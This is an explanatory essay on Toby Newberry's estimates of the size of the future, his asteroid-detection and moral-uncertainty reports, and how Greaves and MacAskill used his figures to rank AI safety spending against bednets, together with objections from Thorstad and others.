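# Toby Newberry on the size of the future, moral uncertainty and the priority of AI risk

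## Newberry's three reports and the question they address

Many more people may live in the future than have lived so far, and philosophers disagree about how much that possibility should influence what people work on today. In 2021 Toby Newberry, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote three reports relevant to this question. The first estimates how many lives the future holds. The second assesses how cost-effective it is to search for asteroids that could hit the Earth. The third, written with the philosopher Toby Ord, proposes a way to make decisions when you are unsure which moral theory is true.

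None of the three is mainly about artificial intelligence (AI). The link to AI risk comes from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) published a month after Newberry's first two reports came out. It uses his figures to argue that money spent on AI safety can do far more expected good than the best-evidenced ways of saving lives now.

### Macrostrategy and longtermism

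The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that much of its work was called macrostrategy, which Bostrom defined as the study of how present-day actions may affect humanity's long-term outcomes. The institute described this work more practically on its *Research Scholars Programme* page, as finding out which actions are particularly valuable for the long term and how to think about that. Newberry was a scholar on this programme, which began in 2018 and paid early-career researchers for two years to work mostly on their own projects.

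Macrostrategy included the search for "crucial considerations", which are facts or arguments that radically change how valuable one course of action seems compared with another. Sandberg compares finding one to realising that you have been holding the map upside down. The size of the future is an obvious candidate. If only a few more generations are coming, most of the good anyone can do is for people alive now or soon to be born, but that may be badly wrong if trillions of people are coming.

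People who think it is wrong often call themselves longtermists. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad define longtermism in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) as, roughly, the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do now. By "the far future" they mean everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years away. Their claim is about the most important decisions people face, such as how a society spends its money or which career someone picks. In those decisions, they argue, any option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

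To accept this, you have to believe that the future is large, that people today can change it in a direction they can foresee, and that later lives count morally. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state the moral claim in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, where they say that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. Newberry's first report is about the size of the future, and his asteroid report about whether present action can affect it. The report with Ord bears on what to do if you only half believe the moral claim.

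An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page includes both parts of this definition. The second part can cover cases like one Greaves and MacAskill describe, in which an authoritarian ruler uses advanced AI to make his ideology last indefinitely. A vast population might live under such a regime, but most of what was worth hoping for could still be lost. Because Newberry counts lives, his number measures the loss from extinction but is a much poorer guide to futures that are full of people and go badly.

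### The stakes

In *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), Newberry gives two estimates. The first, meant to be hard to dispute, is at least 100 trillion lives even if humanity never leaves the Earth. The second, his best guess, is around 10^30 lives, allowing for space settlement and for minds that run on computers. For comparison, about 100 billion people have ever lived. He counts in "human-life-equivalents", so descendants who are no longer human still count if they matter morally as much as we do. He labels the report a working draft that likely contains errors.

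Both figures are expected numbers. To find an expected number of lives, you list the possible futures, multiply the number of lives in each by its probability, and add up the results. The total can be far from any number that is likely to occur, so it is not a forecast. You calculate expected value the same way for anything you care about, such as lives, money or welfare.

An example from Greaves and MacAskill shows why. A future of 10 billion lives per century for a million years, or 10,000 centuries, would contain 10^14 (100 trillion) lives. A 50% chance that humanity dies out before any of this happens would only halve the expected total. If there were instead a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years, which comes to 10^18 lives, that chance would contribute 10^16 expected lives and make the expected total about a hundred times larger.

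The two changes can also go together. Here is a person who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome:

| Possible future | Probability | Lives in that future | Contribution to the expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 billion lives per century for a million years | 39% | 10^14 | about 4 × 10^13 |
| A trillion lives per century for 100 million years | 1% | 10^18 | 10^16 |

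This person thinks there will probably be no future people, but their expected number of future people is still about 10^16. They would have to be about 99% sure of extinction to bring it back down to 10^14.

Almost the whole total comes from the last row, though, and its 1% probability is open to question. If the right figure is 0.001%, the last row adds only 10^13 and the ordinary future matters more again. Newberry thinks it would be overconfident to put the probability of the grand futures close to zero, and his case for a vast expected future depends on that judgement. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy for the worry, and they rerun their argument with much lower totals to see which parts still hold.

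### Bostrom's earlier figures

Newberry found no serious earlier attempt to estimate the expected number of future lives. United Nations population projections stop at the end of this century. Bostrom came closest in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that at least 10^35 human lives could exist over the whole future given known physical limits, and at least 10^58 if some of them are digital.

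For the lower figure, Bostrom assumed that a tenth of the stars within reach have a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If each life lasts a century, that is 10^16 lives per planet. For the higher figure, he replaced biological humans with emulations of human brains, run on computers that would collect most of the energy of their stars.

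Newberry gives two reasons why these figures are not a precedent for his own. Bostrom counted lives that could exist, without discounting for the chance that they never will. He also chose extremely cautious assumptions, such as a billion people per star system, which is less than almost every estimate of what the Earth alone can support. Leaving out the probabilities makes the figures too high as expected values, while the caution makes them too low, so you can't tell from the figures alone which way to correct them.

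Newberry does take the ratio between the two numbers from Bostrom. The digital figure is 10^23 times the biological one, which suggests that a digital life could need vastly fewer resources than a biological one. He adds that Bostrom did not intend the ratio as a rule for every scale.

### Whether present action can change anything

However many people are coming, the number is of little practical use if nobody today can foresee how their actions will affect them. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, offers asteroid detection as a counterexample to this kind of scepticism. Since the mid-1990s, astronomers have tracked more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, at a total cost he puts at about $600 million. He asks what it would have been worth paying, beforehand, to learn what they learned. His formula is short:

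Cost per life saved = cost of the search ÷ (P × D × A)

P is the probability of an impact in the next century, D is the expected number of lives lost if one occurs, and A is the chance that early warning averts the loss.

Newberry first calculates the cost per life saved for asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide, assuming that they could kill a great many people but not everyone. P is 1 in 5,000 and D is 1.9 billion deaths. For A he uses 1 in 20, which he admits is a placeholder. On these figures, the search cost about $31,600 per life saved. He then turns to asteroids of 10 kilometres or more and assumes a 1% chance that such an impact would end the species. P drops to 1 in 1.5 million, and D becomes 1% of all future lives, based on the first report's estimates of the size of the future. If humanity stays on Earth, D is 10^12 lives and the cost is about $18,000 per life saved. If humanity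 would otherwise have settled the Solar System, D is 10^25 lives and each dollar saved around 500 million lives.

The last two results are for the same search and the same asteroids, and differ only in the assumed size of the future. Newberry also notes that the most effective traditional charities save a life for about $3,500. So on the Earth-bound figure, asteroid detection is more cost-effective than ordinary government spending, which often values a life at around $9 million, but less cost-effective than the best charities. It becomes more cost-effective than those charities only if the future is larger.

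I would not rely on the exact dollar amounts, and neither does Newberry. He calls the extinction version a tentative upper bound because scientists do not agree that even a very large impact would kill everyone. His more modest claim, that at least one thing people have already done foreseeably improved humanity's chances, is better supported. But asteroids are an unusually easy case, because past impacts give us a fairly good idea of how often they hit.

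### Doubt about the moral theory

Someone could accept all the numbers so far and still be unsure that they matter much. Greaves and MacAskill first assume that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, so that each additional happy life makes the world better. They then argue that their conclusion also holds under several other assumptions. But many people suspect, without being certain, that morality is mainly about those who already exist, or about keeping promises and respecting rights.

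Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, contrast it with uncertainty about facts. If you don't know whether it will rain, you are unsure what to wear because you lack a fact about the weather. If you don't know whether eating meat is wrong, you may be unsure what to have for dinner even though you know every relevant fact about the animal and the meal.

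The size of the future makes the problem more acute. Suppose your credence in a theory, meaning the chance you give it of being right, is 5%, and on that theory 10^30 lives are at stake in some decision. Your other 95% is in theories on which a few thousand lives are at stake. If you multiply credence by stakes, the first theory determines your choice, and it would do so even at a credence of one in a billion. Newberry and Ord call this fanaticism. They suggest imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, regardless of how much is at stake on that theory. Their worked example is a choice between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, so applying the idea to the far future takes a further step.

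### Where AI comes in

In Newberry's estimate, AI is the route to digital persons, his term for successors of humanity who matter morally and run on computers. He cites two surveys of machine learning experts to show that this prospect deserves some credence. In one, from 2016, more than 300 experts gave on average a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. He then lowers the probability of digital persons a little, because a machine could be that capable without being a person in the moral sense. The remaining probability still raises the expected number of lives enormously.

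In this report, AI is mostly a reason to think the future is bigger. Newberry quotes several experts on the overall risk of extinction or existential catastrophe, but he doesn't separate out the part that comes from AI or compare work on AI with work on other risks. Neither of the reports he wrote alone contains a recommendation on AI policy. The fact that many of his colleagues at the institute worked on AI safety and governance is not evidence of his own views on it.

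Greaves and MacAskill, not Newberry, made the cost-effectiveness case for AI work. They used Newberry's figures for futures on Earth, in the Solar System and across the Milky Way, but judged for themselves how many lives to expect overall. They also used his assumptions about how likely a large asteroid impact is to cause extinction and how much early warning would help. They had no Newberry report on AI to draw on, so they supplied the probability of an AI catastrophe and the effect of spending on it themselves, and they say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates.

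## The expected number of future lives

Newberry splits the future into a few scenarios according to how far humanity spreads. For each one, he multiplies the number of centuries it lasts by the number of lives per century, then weights the result by the scenario's probability. He does the weighting with a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly picks the uncertain quantities at random from their ranges and averages the results. Readers can enter their own probabilities. He includes only scenarios that would noticeably change the total, so he leaves out, for example, a future in which people settle Mars and get no further.

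### If humanity stays on Earth

Newberry first estimates how long humanity would last if only nature threatened it. Humans have already survived for a very long time, which would be unlikely if the natural risk of extinction were high. Newberry relies on a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who use this reasoning to put the natural risk almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. At 1 in 87,000, humanity would last another 87,000 years on average. Other evidence suggests it would last longer. Mammal species typically last 1 to 10 million years, and mass extinctions happen only once every 30 to 100 million years. Newberry settles on 1 million years, a figure from Ord's book *The Precipice*.

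For population, he takes the United Nations' 2019 projection of about 11 billion people in 2100 and holds it steady. Published estimates of the Earth's carrying capacity run from 2 billion to thousands of billions, and almost all are above 4 billion, so he regards 11 billion as cautious. The calculation is then:

1 million years = 10,000 centuries

10,000 centuries × 11 billion lives per century = 1.1 × 10^14 lives

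The expected number of future lives is put at 100 trillion, about a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived. The calculation uses the number of people alive at one time as the number of lives per century, which is only right if everyone lives to 100. With today's life expectancy of about 73, a steady population of 11 billion would mean around 15 billion lives per century, so the total is slightly too low. The choice of evidence about how long humanity will last matters more. Using 87,000 years gives about 10^13 lives, and using the rate of mass extinctions gives about 10^16.

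### Why a high risk of extinction lowers the total so little

The million-year figure leaves out the dangers people create for themselves. Newberry lists several estimates of these dangers, some for extinction and some for existential catastrophe more broadly. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 17% over the next century and 50% over the long term.

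A high risk of extinction soon need not lower humanity's expected lifespan. If humanity dies out soon, it loses the million years it would otherwise have expected. If it gets the risk very low and keeps it there, it could gain hundreds of millions of years, since the Earth's biosphere should last about another billion. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction soon, a 49% chance of lasting a million years and a 1% chance of lasting a billion. The expected lifespan is then about 10.5 million years, roughly ten times the original estimate.

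For the two possibilities to cancel out, near-term extinction would have to be about 1,000 times as likely as survival for a billion years. If near-term extinction has a 50% chance, survival for a billion years needs only a 1 in 2,000 chance to balance it. Someone who expects the risk to stay high century after century can accept this arithmetic and still think lasting safety is less likely than that. Newberry calls lasting safety viable but doesn't put a probability on it.

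### Lasting low fertility

The assumption of a steady population of 11 billion looks less cautious now than in 2021. The UN Population Division's latest projections, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), show world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN gives an 80% chance that the peak comes this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

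Some economists expect the population to peak much sooner. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write in their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself and that nothing in an economy pushes the birth rate back up. They expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

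A lower population peak makes little difference to Newberry's total, but what happens after the peak could make a large one. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, 2026) describes a standard set of projections that the demographer Samir KC has extended to 2300. His central scenario has about 4.2 billion people in that year, and his four scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. If the population stayed at 4.2 billion for the rest of the million years, the Earth total would be about 4 × 10^13, still the same general size as Newberry's.

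The serious objection is that the population might never level off. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, follow the UN projection to 2100 and then assume that every country converges on 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. That would mean fewer than 30 billion future births, compared with about 120 billion so far. Any rate between 1.0 and 1.8 gives a similar total of 20 or 30 billion. They worry that, within a few centuries, there could be too few people to run a complex economy or to survive a disaster that a larger population would get through. They don't expect the decline itself to continue until the last couple has one child.

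Their evidence about the near future is strong. They count 27 countries with good records where women born since 1950 have averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives, and the average has not since risen above 2 in any of those countries. They also cite a statistical projection that gives a 90% chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300.

Under Newberry's method, those odds reduce the expected number of future lives only tenfold. A 90% chance of 30 billion more lives and a 10% chance of 10^14 gives an expected total of about 10^13. The chance of recovery would have to be about 1 in 3,000 or lower to bring that total down to tens of billions.

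Recovery could also come after 2300 if groups that have many children, such as the Amish, became a growing share of the population. Geruso and Spears doubt this, because birth rates in such groups are falling too and many of the children leave. They also cite simulations in which the process takes about seven centuries to matter, which is too slow for the period they care about. But births roughly halve each century on their 1.66 path, so there would still be more than a million a year seven centuries from now. Recovery at that point would not obviously be too late for a species that might last a million years.

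The objection weakens the grander scenarios more. In *depopulation and longtermism*, a summary of the published chapter, Geruso allows that the population might stabilise at a few hundred million, but points out that it might not take a huge disaster to wipe out a population that small. A world with so few scientists and engineers might also never settle space. So low fertility is a reason to think space settlement less likely, as well as to expect fewer people on Earth.

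### Settling space

In the Solar System scenario, Newberry takes a million years as the shortest plausible duration and 5 billion years, when the main phase of the Sun's life ends, as the longest. He treats every duration in between as equally likely, which gives an average of about 2.5 billion years. Energy sets the carrying capacity. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so he multiplies the Earth's population by two billion:

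2 billion × 11 billion ≈ 2 × 10^19 lives per century

25 million centuries × 2 × 10^19 lives per century = 5 × 10^26 lives, or about 10^27

Treating all durations as equally likely is crude. It implies only a 2% chance that a civilisation spread across the Solar System would last less than 100 million years, and we have no evidence either way because no species has ever left its planet. But if you spread the probability evenly across orders of magnitude instead, so that 1 to 10 million years is as likely as 100 million to a billion, the average only drops to about 600 million years. That cuts the total to about a quarter of its previous value, a small change for numbers this large.

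Whether humanity could fill the Solar System at all matters far more. Newberry argues that no known law of physics rules this out, that people have already sent spacecraft to many parts of the Solar System, and that you would need strong evidence to be confident it will stay out of reach for thousands of years. He points out that even a one-in-a-million chance of filling it would add 10^21 expected lives.

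After the Solar System, Newberry considers the Milky Way and then the "affectable universe", which is everything humanity could ever influence and contains about 20 billion galaxies. He uses 10 trillion years as the longest possible duration, by which time stars will almost have stopped forming. He halves the resulting average in case the vacuum of space is unstable and eventually collapses. He thinks it would be overconfident to rule out humanity ever reaching other stars, given that the Voyager probes launched in the 1970s are already leaving the Solar System. The evidence for travel between galaxies is only theoretical, so he gives that possibility less weight.

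### Digital persons

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Newberry supposes that a computer could support a digital person on roughly the same power, and that 1% of the available energy is used to run digital people. In the Solar System, 1% of the Sun's output is on the order of 10^24 watts, and dividing by 20 gives roughly 10^23 digital people. He then scales this estimate up by the number of stars in the galaxy and the number of galaxies within reach.

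| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Affectable universe | 10^10 | 10^35 | 10^45 |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe, digital | 10^10 | 10^44 | 10^54 |

Newberry means the rows for digital persons as illustrations of scale, and they depend heavily on the inputs. For the Earth he gives 140 trillion digital persons, which follows from a footnote that uses 170,000 terawatts of sunlight and 12 watts per person. The main text uses 1,730 terawatts and 20 watts, which give less than a trillion.

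Newberry also assumes that the unit being counted, a "human-life-equivalent", will keep its moral meaning over billions of years, whatever humanity's successors are like. That is a large assumption even for biological descendants, and for digital ones it isn't always clear where one individual stops and the next begins.

The two surveys of AI experts behind Newberry's case for digital persons are now mainly of historical interest. He says the earlier one, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), supports the 2016 survey's date of 2061 because its median date was 2075. But 2075 was the earlier survey's date for 90% confidence, and its date for 50% confidence was 2040.

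Later surveys have mostly produced earlier dates. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and those surveyed in 2023 gave the same chance by 2047, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 2023 researchers answered 2116.

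*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a more recent expert survey, from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100, and put the most likely date, if it happens, at around 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047. Even these dates may be too late, because while the survey was still open, a new model almost reached the level on one software benchmark that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

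Whether this happens in 2047 or 2061 makes no difference to a future measured in billions of years, but both dates are relevant to the low-fertility objection because they come centuries before the population would get very small. None of these surveys covered whether the machines would be persons in the moral sense, which is the part of Newberry's argument with the least evidence.

The most detailed recent estimate is Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Shiller counts AI systems with enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. He chose traits that make a system look like a candidate for moral concern, but he too leaves open whether it really is one. He estimates demand for such systems use by use, from virtual friends to replacements for office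 workers, and separately estimates how many the world's AI chips could run. Together, the estimates suggest there could be hundreds of millions of these systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude.

Shiller's forecast of billions of digital persons in 2050 is tens of thousands of times smaller than the 140 trillion that Newberry thinks the Earth could support, but the two are compatible because Newberry's figure is a long-run capacity. Shiller expects the number to depend mostly on how many such systems people want, and thinks computing power is unlikely to be the main limit. If that stays true, dividing the available energy by 20 watts gives an upper limit on the number of digital persons but is a poor guide to the actual number. The total also depends on how he counts them. One model on one group of chips might act as virtual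 friends to a hundred people, and Shiller would count that as a hundred digital persons.

### Checking the totals

Some of the totals in Newberry's working draft do not follow from their inputs. The recalculation below, which is not his, only multiplies the numbers he printed.

As a test, he imagines an extremely conservative reader who gives humanity no chance of reaching other stars and a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System. This reader also thinks that only a trillionth of future resources will go to digital persons, each of whom needs a billionth of what a biological person needs. Newberry's table gives this reader an expected 10^28 lives. By hand:

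Solar System: 10^27 lives × 1/10,000 = 10^23

Digital persons: 10^-12 of resources × 10^9 efficiency = 1/1,000, which adds 0.1%

Earth: about 10^14, too small to affect the total

So the answer is about 10^23 lives, 100,000 times smaller than the printed figure. The printed figure can't be right on these inputs, because it is larger than the 10^27 lives this reader would expect if settling the Solar System were certain.

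Newberry's best guess of 10^30 future lives is low given his own views on space settlement. His Milky Way scenario has 10^36 lives, so anyone who gives it more than a one in a million chance will expect more than 10^30. For the affectable universe, the threshold is one in 10^15, and including digital persons lowers both thresholds. Yet Newberry calls it highly plausible that humanity could spread across the galaxy once it has settled the Solar System, and he considers it unduly sceptical to think that travel between galaxies is close to impossible. A reader who accepted these views and gave the affectable universe scenario a 1% chance would expect 10^43 lives, even without digital persons. Newberry doesn't give the probabilities behind his best guess.

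The Milky Way row has a separate error. Newberry says he multiplied the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the galaxy, which is at least 100 billion. That gives 2 × 10^30 lives per century, but he lists 10^25.

The Earth-bound figure of 10^14 and the Solar System figure of 10^27 do follow from their inputs. Even the corrected figure for the conservative reader is a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived, so these mistakes don't undermine his main claim that the expected future is vast, but 10^30 is too unreliable to base further conclusions on.

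### The Doomsday Argument

The Doomsday Argument, which Newberry credits to Brandon Carter, concludes that these large estimates must be wrong, whatever the evidence about stars and species. Of everyone who will ever live, only 5% will be among the first 5% to be born, so unless you have some reason to think your place in the order is special, you can be 95% confident that you aren't one of them. If the 100 billion people born so far make up more than 5% of the total, fewer than 2 trillion people will ever live. A future of 10^14 lives would put us in the first 0.1%, and a future of 10^30 would put us far earlier still. Newberry makes three replies.

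First, philosophers don't agree that the argument works. Some of its critics accept the Self-Indication Assumption, under which you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the people who might have existed. On this view, your existence is evidence that there are many people. Suppose the total is either 200 billion or 200 trillion people. Being born early favours the smaller total by a thousand to one, but your existence favours the larger total by the same ratio, so the two cancel exactly.

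This is the best of the three replies if you accept the assumption. But the same reasoning would make you almost certain of any theory that includes enough people, however little other evidence there was for it, and many philosophers find that just as hard to believe.

His second reply is that the Doomsday Argument implies an infinite expected number of people. Under the argument, the chance that the final total is at least 10 times the number born so far is 1 in 10, the chance of at least 1,000 times is 1 in 1,000, and so on. The average of such a distribution is infinite, but only if the total has no upper limit. With a cap of 10^54 lives, the largest figure in Newberry's table, the expected total is about 10^13, which is less than his estimate for the Earth alone, so the reply does little to defend his numbers.

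The third reply is that the argument gives only a starting estimate, which you should revise in light of everything else you know. This reply is good only when people use the argument that way. Often they first estimate how likely each future is from ordinary evidence, and then adjust for their place in the order of all human lives. The adjustment cuts the probability of each future in proportion to its size. A future with a million times more people becomes a million times less likely relative to the others, so it no longer dominates the expected number of future lives.

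So the first reply matters a great deal, and it is still debated. But the expected number of future lives can be large even if the Doomsday Argument probably works. Someone who is 90% sure that it works still gives a 10% chance that it doesn't, so their expected number is at least a tenth of what it would be if they rejected the argument, which is still enormous.

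## From the size of the future to the priority of AI risk

Greaves and MacAskill argue that the best spending on the far future does more good per dollar than the best near-term giving if two premises are true: the future holds a vast number of lives in expectation, and spending now can lower the chance of losing them. The first premise alone isn't enough to decide where to give money. Their standard for near-term giving is insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

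The second premise is the obvious one to doubt, because the effects of most actions seem to fade or become unpredictable within a few decades. Greaves and MacAskill agree that this is often so, but they look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which are conditions the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. If the world might soon settle into a better or worse persistent state, and people can change the odds now, the effect lasts as long as the state does.

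### Asteroids

Asteroid tracking is the example with the best evidence. On Newberry's figures, the search cost about $18,000 per life saved if humanity stays on Earth, which is more than the best charities spend, but a tiny fraction of a cent if humanity would otherwise fill the Solar System. Whether the search was better than charity therefore depends on the size of the future.

Newberry puts the chance that early warning averts the loss at 1 in 20, but he has little evidence for this number. Nobody has ever averted an impact, and he avoids discussing deflection in detail partly because the information could be dangerous. As the philosopher David Thorstad explains in *High risk, low reward*, a technology that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it, and mining or military uses might make that more likely.

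Greaves and MacAskill use a cost of $71 million, the total up to 2012, instead of Newberry's $600 million. This lowers the Earth-bound cost to about $2,000 per life, which is better than bednets. The lower figure may be fairer for extinction risk, because by 2012 the survey had found every asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide in 99% of the sky.

Further tracking looks much less promising. Newberry estimates that finding the remaining large asteroids would cost $1.2 billion, or just under $1,800 per life saved. He assumes a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid causes extinction in the next century, and that finding it would remove the danger. Greaves and MacAskill take the same number from the same book by Ord, but use it as the chance of a collision. If you put back Newberry's own 1% chance that a collision causes extinction and 1 in 20 chance of averting it, the cost is about $3.6 million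 per life saved.

### The calculation for AI

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill consider artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that it causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction, or worse, within a century. They also assume that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avoid at least 1% of those catastrophes:

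0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, per $1 billion

1 in 100,000 ÷ 10 million = 1 in a trillion per $100

They multiply this by three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The main estimate is 10^24, the low estimate is 10^18, and the restricted estimate, which leaves out space settlement and digital persons, is 10^14. They do the same for asteroids and pandemics. For pandemics, they assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction by 1%. The table gives the expected number of lives saved per $100.

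| Spending | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past asteroid tracking | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Tracking the remaining asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, past asteroid tracking is only twice as good as bednets, and nobody can fund it any more. Of the things people could still fund, only AI safety does better than bednets. So the claim that strong longtermism holds even for a future on Earth depends on the AI safety estimate, which has the least evidence behind it. The 0.1% figure for the risk is cautious compared with the expert surveys they cite, which mostly put it between 1% and 10%. But the 1% figure for what a billion dollars achieves is their own judgement, and they cite no measurement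 of it.

You can also turn the calculation around and ask how large the future has to be for AI spending to match bednets:

0.025 lives ÷ 1 in a trillion = 25 billion lives

This figure is not in their paper, but it follows from their inputs. It is a quarter of the number of people who have ever lived and 1/4,000 of the restricted estimate. Even if fertility stays low forever, the 20 or 30 billion births still to come would be close to break-even.

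Once the future holds much more than 25 billion lives, a larger total doesn't change whether AI safety or bednets come out ahead. The largest totals still get attention, as in a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), where the minister Andrew Leigh cited Newberry for an estimate in which future people outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one. The case for AI safety depends more on what a billion dollars of spending achieves. If it prevents 1/4,000 as much risk as Greaves and MacAskill assume, it only equals bednets on the restricted estimate. If it makes a catastrophe more likely, for example by helping companies build powerful systems sooner, a larger future increases the expected harm.

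Greaves and MacAskill reply that a society unsure what works could pay for research into the question, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. For their thesis to fail, these options would also have to be nearly useless. This is a good defence of caring about the far future, but a weaker defence of funding AI safety now, because the research might support spending the money on something else.

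Their argument also appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) cite a 2023 version. Its scenario totals are the same as in the 2021 version, ranging from 10^14 lives on Earth to 10^45 across the Milky Way with digital life.

### If the danger never passes

Thorstad's main objection is that preventing extinction this century secures very little if the next century is just as dangerous. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a model in which every century of human existence is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity is sure to survive this century, the number of centuries it can expect, counting this one, is:

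1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6. If that were the risk of extinction in every century, humanity could expect to last six centuries and include 66 billion more lives, at 11 billion per century. For humanity to expect 10^14 lives, Newberry's total for the Earth, the risk would have to be roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. That is Ord's estimate of the risk from nature alone, so Newberry's total is about what humanity could expect if it removed every risk it creates.

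Surprisingly, Thorstad's model also implies that halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. The cut from 20% prevents more extinction this century, but the future it saves is shorter by the same factor. A higher risk therefore doesn't make the same proportional cut more valuable unless the risk later falls, though people who want others to worry about extinction often argue that the risk is very high.

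With 66 billion lives at stake, AI work is still more cost-effective than bednets. On the AI inputs above, each $100 gives a one in a trillion chance of saving those lives. That is an expected 0.066 lives per $100, or about $1,500 per life, which is 2.6 times as cost-effective as bednets. The figure for past asteroid tracking falls to about 0.00003 lives per $100, and the figure for pandemic spending to about 0.00001. The objection therefore weakens the case for AI work less than it weakens strong longtermism, which needs far-future benefits to be many times larger than near-term ones.

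Someone who believes the total risk is 1 in 6 probably thinks 0.1% is too low for AI. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%. If a billion dollars still removes 1% of that risk, $100 saves 6.6 lives even if every later century is just as dangerous.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adds that estimates like Newberry's count how many people a place could support, when they should count how many are likely to live there. He says the objections are stronger together. Suppose 20 to 30 billion people are yet to be born, with births halving each century. A constant 1 in 6 risk then reduces the total to between 17 and 26 billion, because most births come early. On the original 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe, AI safety is then at best about as good as bednets.

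### The time of perils

The usual reply is the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that existential risk is high now because people have acquired powerful technologies before learning to manage them, but that if humanity survives this period, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. If so, surviving this century would give humanity a good chance of a very long future.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the argument, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. He considers cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century, since humanity will probably die out before reaching safety anyway.

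Thorstad then examines three reasons to expect safety soon. The astronomer Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that they say little about how this would reduce the risk by the large factor they need. Leopold Aschenbrenner has an economic model in which richer societies value extra consumption less and safety more, so they spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. He objects that the model treats consumption as the cause of the risk, whereas most people who think the risk is high blame technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

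The third reason is space settlement. Having people on several planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but those are a small part of the risk. A superintelligent system that had taken over the Earth could probably take over a colony on Mars without much trouble.

These are good reasons to doubt that safety is close, but Thorstad concludes only that the arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive. That leaves room for a modest probability that it is true, which is enough to matter. If you think there is a 1% chance that surviving this century leads to lasting safety and 10^14 lives, that adds 10^12 expected lives, about 15 times the 66 billion. The safe future would add less than 66 billion only if the chance were below about 1 in 1,500.

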